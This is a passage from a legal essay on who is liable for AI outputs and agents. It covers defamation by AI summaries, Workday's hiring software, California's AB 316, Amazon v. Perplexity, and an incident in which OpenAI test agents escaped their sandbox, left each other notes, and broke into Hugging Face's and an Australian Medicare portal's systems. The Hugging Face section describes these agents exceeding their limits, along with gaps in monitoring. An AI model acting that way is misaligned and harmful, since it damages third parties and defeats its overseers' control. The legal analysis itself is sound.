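The results in Berlin and Munich are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and Google's summary seems to have reported its sources fairly accurately. In Munich, the summary contained accusations that its sources did not. A Frankfurt court had already made a similar distinction in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The Frankfurt court rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because the summary was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

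### Proving fault in American defamation cases

In a defamation case, an American court must decide both whose statement it was and whether the speaker was at fault. Because the constitution protects free speech, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence.

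The radio host Mark Walters could prove neither in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The suit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon found that the answer was wrong and did not publish it. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader, given ChatGPT's warnings and the circumstances, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent things. The judge thought accepting this argument would make OpenAI strictly liable for mistakes, when the law required proof of carelessness.

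The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over false statements by its AI. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The ruling only allows the suit to continue, and Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* describes Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain as unusually permissive. The judge put off the novel questions, according to Claims Journal (2026). One concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot.

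The chatbot's statements about its own training are weak evidence of malice, because a model that invents facts about Starbuck can invent those too. Evidence that particular people at Google knew about a false statement and let the model keep making it would be much stronger. The fault requirement therefore makes complaints important in America too, though for a different reason than in Munich.

A human writer who makes up an accusation knows it is invented, so a plaintiff who can prove the invention has nearly proved malice. When a model makes one up, there may be no person who knew. Here the law does treat software more leniently than people, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warned when they proposed objective standards for AI.

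### Workday as the employers' agent

Part of American discrimination law avoids this problem because it does not require proof of intent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Workday's software receives and screens job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

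His main claims are for disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 and 180 of every 1,000 aged 40 or older, so that older applicants pass at 60 percent of the younger applicants' rate. The older applicants don't have to prove that anyone wanted to exclude them. The defendant would have to show that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

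These laws mainly restrict employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley first argued that it was an employment agency, which the laws also cover. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected this because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But in July 2024 it accepted that Workday could be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent falls within the statutes' definition of "employer", so applicants can sue it directly.

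The agent in this ruling is Workday, a company that can make contracts, owe duties and pay damages. Workday uses its software to do the work. The judge, Rita Lin, saw no reason to distinguish between giving the task to software and giving it to people, and thought that such a distinction could gut discrimination law. By the same reasoning, a recruitment firm whose staff read every application could be an agent. The maker of a spreadsheet program presumably would not be, even if an employer used the program to sort applicants, because the employer would still be choosing whom to reject.

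Mobley has so far offered mostly allegations. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, his unbroken run of rejections and his claim that Workday trained its tools on biased data were enough for the case to continue. The rejections alone would be weak proof at trial, since one man can fail to get 100 jobs for many reasons. The quick reply at night suggests that no person read his application, but a machine can reject someone for a lawful reason. Comparing how often the software recommended older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would give much better evidence, and Workday is more likely than Mobley to have the records needed to do this.

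On 16 May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's system and allegedly been denied recommendations. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of people. The ruling was a conditional certification, which has a low bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Mobley had to allege a common policy, and Workday's use of its AI recommendation system was enough. Applicants had to opt in by 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

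In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have agreed. Their rulings do not bind courts in California, but the argument could eventually defeat the age claim on appeal. It did not end the case, and Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the court's order of 6 March as "not much, carry on".

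Workday later argued that California's discrimination law does not cover applicants when both they and the jobs are outside the state. In June 2026 Judge Lin let those claims continue because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's headquarters in California, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

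### Why nobody had to examine the software's mind

The tribunal treated Moffatt much as if an airline clerk had given the wrong advice, and Workday's applicants can sue much as if its staff had rejected them. Neither the tribunal nor the court had to find that software owed anyone a duty or had a mental state. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, and the Workday court treated the software as the way a company did its job. This approach is simpler than the as-if-human test because the court applies an existing rule to a real company without imagining a human in the machine's place.

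Treating the software's output as the company's own works in these cases because none of the rules requires knowledge or intent. The injunction in Munich did not require fault, disparate impact does not require intent, and negligence depends on the care the company took. Attributing a statement to the company is not enough when a rule requires somebody to have known it was false, as Walters found in his American defamation case. Most serious crimes also require somebody to have had a particular state of mind.

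### What California's AB 316 takes away

In California, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assembly Bill 316, which created this rule, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. It therefore covers a model's developer, a business that adapts the model and a person who gives it a task.

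Take the roofing company whose AI agent falsely told a homeowner that her roof might collapse, and who paid $8,000 for repairs as a result. If she sues in California, the company can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent wrote the email on its own. But she still has to prove her case. For a negligence claim, that would include showing that the company was careless to let the agent send safety warnings unchecked.

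The statute also expressly preserves the company's other defences. The company can offer evidence that its conduct did not cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It can also argue that somebody else was partly at fault, such as the developer or an inspector who wrote a misleading report. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill.

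A careful company still wins an ordinary negligence case under AB 316, so the statute does not create strict liability. If the homeowner's claim already carries strict liability, as a defective product claim can, it still does, and the statute only stops the defendant from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

A defence based on foreseeability can come close to the defence that the statute bans. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it may be able to argue that no one could have predicted what the agent would do. Another analysis by the California Legislature explains what the bill was meant to prevent. Under ordinary tort law, an independent force can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and companies might argue that an AI's decision was such a force. AB 316 should prevent a company from relying on the AI's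 independence alone, but judges will still have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really the banned defence in different words.

The ban could also affect how much a victim receives. In California, a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $500,000 for pain and suffering and put 40 percent of the fault on the AI itself, the victim would lose $200,000, because the AI has no money. AB 316 lets defendants blame another "person or entity", and an AI system is probably neither, so the jury should divide the whole award among people and companies. But it does not say which of them performed the AI's act, which is especially hard to decide when a user gives a task to another company's agent.

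Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It is narrow, since Air Canada made a similar argument and lost even though no such statute applied. The ban probably helps most by sparing victims with small claims from having to pay a lawyer to defeat that argument.

### Whether a laxer rule would reward replacing staff

The security technologist Bruce Schneier defends this approach in *AI and Liability* (2026). A company is liable if its human writers produce false summaries, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. Excusing companies when an AI makes the same mistakes would be "a massive handout", he argues, because they could replace their staff with something cheaper and also avoid responsibility. Abbott uses the same reasoning to argue for neutrality, but he applied it mainly to rules that favour people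 over machines in accidents.

A hypothetical airline shows how the incentive works. It receives a million enquiries a year, and each wrong answer costs a customer $100. Its staff cost $2 million and are wrong 1 percent of the time. A chatbot would cost $1.5 million and be wrong 3 percent of the time.

| What the airline must pay for | Annual cost with staff | Annual cost with chatbot | Cheaper for the airline |
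|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | $3.0 million | $4.5 million | Staff |
| Only wrong answers from staff | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | Chatbot |
| All wrong answers, but one victim in ten claims | $2.1 million | $1.8 million | Chatbot |

If the airline pays for every mistake, it keeps its staff, who do less harm. If it pays only for its staff's mistakes, it saves $1.5 million by switching to the chatbot, while its customers, who used to be compensated in full, lose $3 million. Schneier is right up to this point, but the last row shows that equal rules may not be enough. Moffatt spent fifteen months pursuing a few hundred dollars, and most people would have given up. If only one victim in ten claims, the airline switches to the more harmful chatbot even though the law treats staff and software identically. Regulators or collective lawsuits would have to make the airline pay for the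 rest of the harm.

The strongest case against Schneier concerns Google more than Air Canada. Before AI Overviews, Google answered the same searches with a list of links, for which it had limited liability, rather than with text from staff writers. The summaries are free, and much of their benefit goes to people who find an answer faster. If Google must pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may withdraw summaries that do more good than harm. Grünecker warns that provider liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. To avoid liability, Google might refuse to summarise complaints about any business, including complaints about real scams.

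The number of summaries makes this worry more serious. An analysis for The New York Times found that 91 percent of Google's AI Overviews were correct, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10 percent would mean 16,000 wrong summaries every second. His figure is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces a summary. Most errors also harm nobody, but even a small fraction of that number could lead to more lawsuits than any newspaper faces.

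Schneier thinks forcing Google to make such errors extremely rare would be a good outcome. He mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. It is hard to justify making MacIsaac bear the loss because other people got quick answers. Google can also reduce the risk without dropping the feature by checking accusations about named people and businesses against the linked pages before showing them. That check would have caught the worst errors in the Munich case.

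The objection is a stronger argument for limiting how much Google pays than for exempting it from liability for its summaries. A court could order Google to correct any false summary it learns of, and award damages only if Google had been careless in checking or had ignored a complaint. An airline has less reason to ask for such leniency, because it chooses which questions its chatbot answers, knows its own refund policy, and keeps the fare when a customer believes a wrong answer.

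## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when an agent acts for its user

Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software worked for companies, so it was fairly natural to treat their actions as the companies' own. A shopping agent works for the customer, but the company that built it may still make most of the decisions. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court had to decide which of the two was acting, and it chose the customer.

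### An unwelcome shopper

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, and repeated this once the Assistant was shopping there.

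Much of the dispute was about whether Perplexity had disguised the Assistant. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. An agent can identify itself with a "user-agent string", a line of text that a program sends when it requests a page. Perplexity decided not to send one showing that the Assistant was active. Amazon still blocked the Assistant for a while, then accused Perplexity of disguising it to get around the block.

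Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, saying that Perplexity's agent endangered Amazon customers' accounts. Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that Perplexity thought Amazon was protecting its advertising revenue, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs".

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the customer data they had collected there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August a three-judge panel threw it out.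 Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges, but on 10 September the court left the panel's decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### "Whoever . . . intentionally accesses"

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the same words define both a crime and a ground for private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

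Earlier cases under the Act were nearly always about authorisation. The Ninth Circuit did not reach that question because it thought Amazon would probably fail to prove access. In 2021 the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The Ninth Circuit judges traced the path of the data to determine who had entered Amazon's system. Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find batteries on Amazon.

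1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If the customer is logged in, the browser sends the stored login token too.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. An AI system on those servers works out what to do next and sends back an instruction, such as clicking on a product.
4. The Assistant clicks, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon.

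McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) say in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* that only the browser contacts Amazon and that the customer's password stays on the customer's device. They wrote the brief for a digital rights group and several other organisations that supported Perplexity. The court thought their account of the system was the clearest it had.

The judges concluded that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. They decided that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity entering it by using the Assistant as its tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this alone did not amount to entry. Nor could the Assistant itself have accessed Amazon, because "whoever" means a person. The court wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted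 in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

That sentence, which has attracted the most attention, decides less than it seems to. In federal criminal law "whoever" includes companies, so the word excludes the Assistant but not Perplexity, and a tool can belong to a company as easily as to a customer. The path the data takes can't settle the matter alone either. A criminal who steers a hijacked computer into a bank's network has surely entered it, even if his own machine never contacts the bank. Perplexity differs from him because the computer's owner asked the company for help. The ruling therefore depends heavily on the user being in charge, but the judges did not say how much direction a user has to give.

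The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding that crime. The judges thought Congress probably did not intend this in a law against hackers.

Amazon's second claim, under a similar California statute, failed for the same reason. That reason is less convincing here, because the California law also covers someone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed". When Perplexity's servers send the Assistant a command to click on a product page, they cause the browser to contact Amazon, in the ordinary sense of "cause". The court replied only that the law still concerned the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was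 the user.

### Facebook's precedent and Amazon's paper towels

Judge Chesney had started with authorisation, finding strong evidence that the Assistant entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She thought the customers' permission was not enough, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a rival social network and kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the members.

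The two cases look much alike, with Amazon in Facebook's place, but the panel gave two reasons for treating them differently. First, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's computer. Second, the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook, because the argument was about permission. The panel also considered a 2022 case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, and accepted that the Assistant did more than that.

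*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticizes Chesney's short order for not addressing whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant using a borrowed password. But the appeals court's answer also has a weakness, which Amazon used in its petition for a new hearing. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon pointed out that a user may just say "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, uses the customer's stored login details and clicks through the protected pages. The customer never chose to visit Amazon, so Amazon argues that Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions".

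This is Amazon's best argument. The customer showed general consent by installing the Assistant, giving it a way into an Amazon account and wanting it to buy something, but that hardly shows an intention to enter Amazon on that occasion. If the customer did not intentionally access Amazon, and neither Perplexity nor the Assistant accessed it at all, then a purchase took place inside a password-protected account that nobody "accessed" in the sense of the Act. The court's rule works much better when the customer names the shop.

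### A human shopper with the customer's password

Suppose the customer hires a woman to do his shopping and gives her his Amazon password. Amazon writes to forbid her from using the account, but she logs in from her own laptop and buys the batteries. She is a person who deliberately entered Amazon's system, so hardly anyone would say that only the customer had accessed it.

The dispute would then be about authorisation, and she might well lose. The judges in *Power Ventures* compared the company to a person who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank bans him, he cannot insist on entering. A shopper buying batteries is much less dangerous, but the court's reasoning required only that Facebook had clearly withdrawn its permission.

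Her laptop makes the comparison with the Assistant imperfect, so suppose instead that she works in Perplexity's office and never contacts Amazon directly. She sees pictures of the customer's screen and sends back clicks, like a technician repairing a computer remotely. The data now follow the same path as in the real case. It still seems natural to say that she went into the account, perhaps together with the customer. Since companies act through their employees, Perplexity would have a hard time denying that it went in too.

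By this comparison, the ruling treats a company that uses software more leniently than one that employs people for the same work. The judge in the Workday case had refused to draw that kind of distinction. Here the court seems to have drawn it unintentionally, by comparing the Assistant with ordinary browser software rather than with a human assistant. At the June hearing, one of its judges, Eric Tung, had suggested a comparison closer to the human one, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

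Perplexity could still win under equal treatment. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published in Reason, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that an account holder should be able to share a password with anyone who acts on the account holder's behalf. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' assignments, and thinks that for legal purposes "she was me". If she had read the messages for her own ends, she would have been in the same position as someone who stole the password. Under this test, the hired shopper and Perplexity would probably both be authorised despite Amazon's objection, at least while they did what the customer wanted. The test would treat people and software alike, but to adopt it the Ninth Circuit would have to limit its decision in *Power Ventures*.

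### If the agent runs elsewhere or exceeds its instructions

Many agents don't run on the user's computer. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. If such an agent bought the batteries, the provider's machines would contact Amazon directly. The panel's main reason for distinguishing *Power Ventures* would no longer apply, and Amazon's refusal of permission might then decide the case, even though the customer's request and the purchase would be the same.

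Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A test based on those connections is a poor guide to who is responsible, because companies can satisfy it by changing where their software runs. The test isn't wholly arbitrary, though, since a provider that runs agents on its own systems may hold thousands of customers' login sessions in one place, and a thief who got in could use them all.

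Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for rather than where it ran. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's request has the user's permission to enter a website, and the website could rebut this by showing that the provider was using the visit for its own purposes. If a customer asked for batteries and the agent also copied years of past orders into the provider's marketing database, the provider would be responsible for that access.

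Wu's test is harder to apply to mistakes. If a customer asks an agent to compare television prices and it buys a television for $900, the customer didn't want the purchase and the provider gained nothing from it. But the customer did intend the agent to enter the account, so a law about unauthorised entry may hardly apply to the unwanted purchase, which is more a matter for contract or negligence law. Treating the agent as its user's tool helps even less when no user requested the intrusion, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

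The court did not decide whether Perplexity could, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's site, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

### What customers may have to answer for

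The court wanted to protect customers from prosecution, but it did so by treating them as the people who access Amazon. Their criminal risk is probably small, because Amazon gave them their accounts and, in the 2021 case, the Supreme Court was reluctant to criminalise people who are allowed to enter a system but use it in a way its owner dislikes. But the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a customer who uses a forbidden agent is authorised. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against customers.

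Amazon's contract with its customers is the more realistic threat. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Wu, those terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of customers who break them by using AI agents, though nothing in the court record suggests that it has closed any because of the Assistant. Suing customers for shopping through an agent would hurt Amazon's business.

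Amazon may also have contract claims against Perplexity. LinkedIn failed to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop a company called hiQ from collecting its members' public profiles. It then won a claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ, as Ropes & Gray recount. To win a similar claim, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted Amazon's terms. If only Perplexity's customers had accepted them, Amazon could try to argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced those customers to break their agreements.

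*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026 that relies more on contract than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that those servers do contact its store directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

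Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a message that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

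## The Hugging Face break-in: a hack that no human ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human had asked them to access those systems, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked its agent to shop for them.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on the tasks escaped this environment, left notes to help one another, and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some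 private data, though none of this improved their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

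An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day.

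### Why the agents' purpose is not OpenAI's

Suppose OpenAI had given the July test to a human employee. He gets stuck, escapes the test network, finds other people's Hugging Face credentials online and uses them to search for the answer. A prosecutor would have little trouble convicting him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law in the Amazon case.

| What the prosecutor must prove | The human tester | OpenAI, with agents in his place |
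|---|---|---|
| Access to a "protected" computer, which covers practically any computer on the internet | Yes | Probably, since OpenAI was running the agents and no outside user had sent them |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Information obtained | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to gain access | Yes, he set out to get in | No employee is known to have had it |

The agents' written reasoning would have helped convict the tester. One agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and called this arguably unauthorised. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in.

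The agents' apparent intent does not automatically count as OpenAI's. An American court can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed partly for its benefit, because the law attributes the employee's acts and state of mind to the employer. No equivalent rule covers software. If an agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's, a court can treat the agent's actions as OpenAI's but must still find that a person had the intent. The people at OpenAI wanted the agents to stay inside the test, even if they did a poor job of keeping them there.

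Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his rival and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. In that case, shooting at the rival was already a crime. A prosecutor couldn't apply the same rule to OpenAI's instruction to break into software, because the intended targets were test programs that OpenAI was entitled to attack, which leaves no criminal intent to transfer.

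Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a more promising route in the Act's recklessness provision. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as reckless disregard of a known risk. But the offence still requires that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

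The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across thousands of computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But he had written the program to get into other people's computers. In a later case, Porsche deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly was faulty and damaged customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face at all.

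Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this could matter if a company deploys capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get results. Under the Supreme Court's test, the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring on the July tests. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone left it off to avoid learning what the agents were doing, rather than out of haste or misplaced confidence in the tests' isolation.

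British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. Such an offence would concern what the company did before the break-in, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in.

### A duty to a stranger

Hugging Face would not have to prove intent in a negligence claim, but it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, even though the two companies had no agreement about the tests.

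Many American courts limit this duty to foreseeable victims. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded and knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which hit Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away.

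Hugging Face has a stronger case than Palsgraf did. If agents trained to exploit software get onto the internet, the obvious potential victims are people who run computers there, and a company that stores AI test data is a more likely target than most. OpenAI didn't have to foresee that its agents would choose this particular company.

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has proposed relaxing the foreseeability requirement when judges decide whether a company owed a duty of care. A judge would then be less able to dismiss a claim at the outset on the ground that nobody could have expected this victim or this kind of harm. The jury could still consider foreseeability when deciding whether the company had been careless and whether the harm was too remote. The proposal has some precedent in ordinary tort law, where the American Law Institute's most recent restatement advises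 judges not to deny a duty on grounds of foreseeability, and courts in Arizona and Iowa have taken that advice.

A less strict test is attractive for AI cases because agents find routes nobody thought of. Under a strict test, a developer might owe less to the victims of an unpredictable system than to those of a predictable one, which would wrongly reward developers of unpredictable systems.

On the other hand, the existing test is not very strict. It doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact route to the harm, and Hugging Face would probably pass. Relaxing the test would also make it more expensive for developers to get rid of weak claims, including small developers whose models other people have modified. And if the change applied only to AI, a company would owe a duty for an agent's bizarre conduct that it would not owe if an employee did the same thing. The case for leaving the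 test alone therefore seems stronger, at least until courts start dismissing deserving claims because of it.

### What OpenAI should have done in July

A court would judge OpenAI's precautions by what a reasonable company would have known at the time, and OpenAI had several warnings.

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to an 11 May paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, about the same test. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the one in the task. That showed agents straying from the assigned method, but was much weaker evidence that they would break into another company.

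The warnings from inside OpenAI were more specific. In late May a team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, and then the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not realise agents had been using the service to communicate.

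This division of knowledge helps OpenAI against a criminal charge, because a prosecutor may find no single person who understood the danger. It helps much less in a negligence case, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless. Lawfare notes that OpenAI's original disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence. In August, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

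Hugging Face's lawyers would probably focus on monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test.

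OpenAI could reply that the "current" version benefits from what it learned afterwards, so the version available in early July might have missed the signs. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such tests of its most capable models, but American evidence rules would prevent Hugging Face from using this later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. Hugging Face could still point out that OpenAI was already using monitoring elsewhere.

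Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $200,000, a break-in would do $5 million of harm, and monitoring would stop nine break-ins in ten. If *p* is the chance of a break-in without monitoring, the expected saving is 0.9 × *p* × $5 million, or $4.5 million × *p*. Monitoring is then worth its cost once *p* exceeds about 4.4 percent, and the warnings matter because they are evidence of how high *p* was.

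A reasonable company might have put the chance at 1 percent before May, which makes the expected saving only $45,000. If it would have raised its estimate to 10 percent after seeing agents reach the internet, the expected saving rises to $450,000, and omitting the monitoring becomes negligent. Nobody knows the real figures, and juries rarely calculate like this, but new evidence of a risk can make an omission careless in July even if it was reasonable in April.

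### After the first break-in

By August 2026, any company testing hacking agents should have known that the agents might leave the test and attack strangers, so the next one to run such a test will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen a break-in. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet.

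Alston & Bird thinks intent will be hard to prove when an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, but this assumes no similar incident has happened before. Evidence of ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis even in a criminal case.

An incident counts in this way only if the defendant knew or should have known about it. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI seems to have found it only in a later review of past agent activity. If so, Hugging Face would have to argue that OpenAI should have known, because a careful company would have noticed in June that one of its agents had hacked a government.

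Foreseeing a danger does not make a company liable for it. If a tester physically disconnects the machines, monitors every agent and has staff ready to stop the test, it may have taken reasonable care even if an agent escapes. Earlier incidents raise the level of care that courts expect. Some legislators have since proposed strict liability, which would make a company liable even if it had taken that care.

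### Proving that carelessness caused a loss the law compensates

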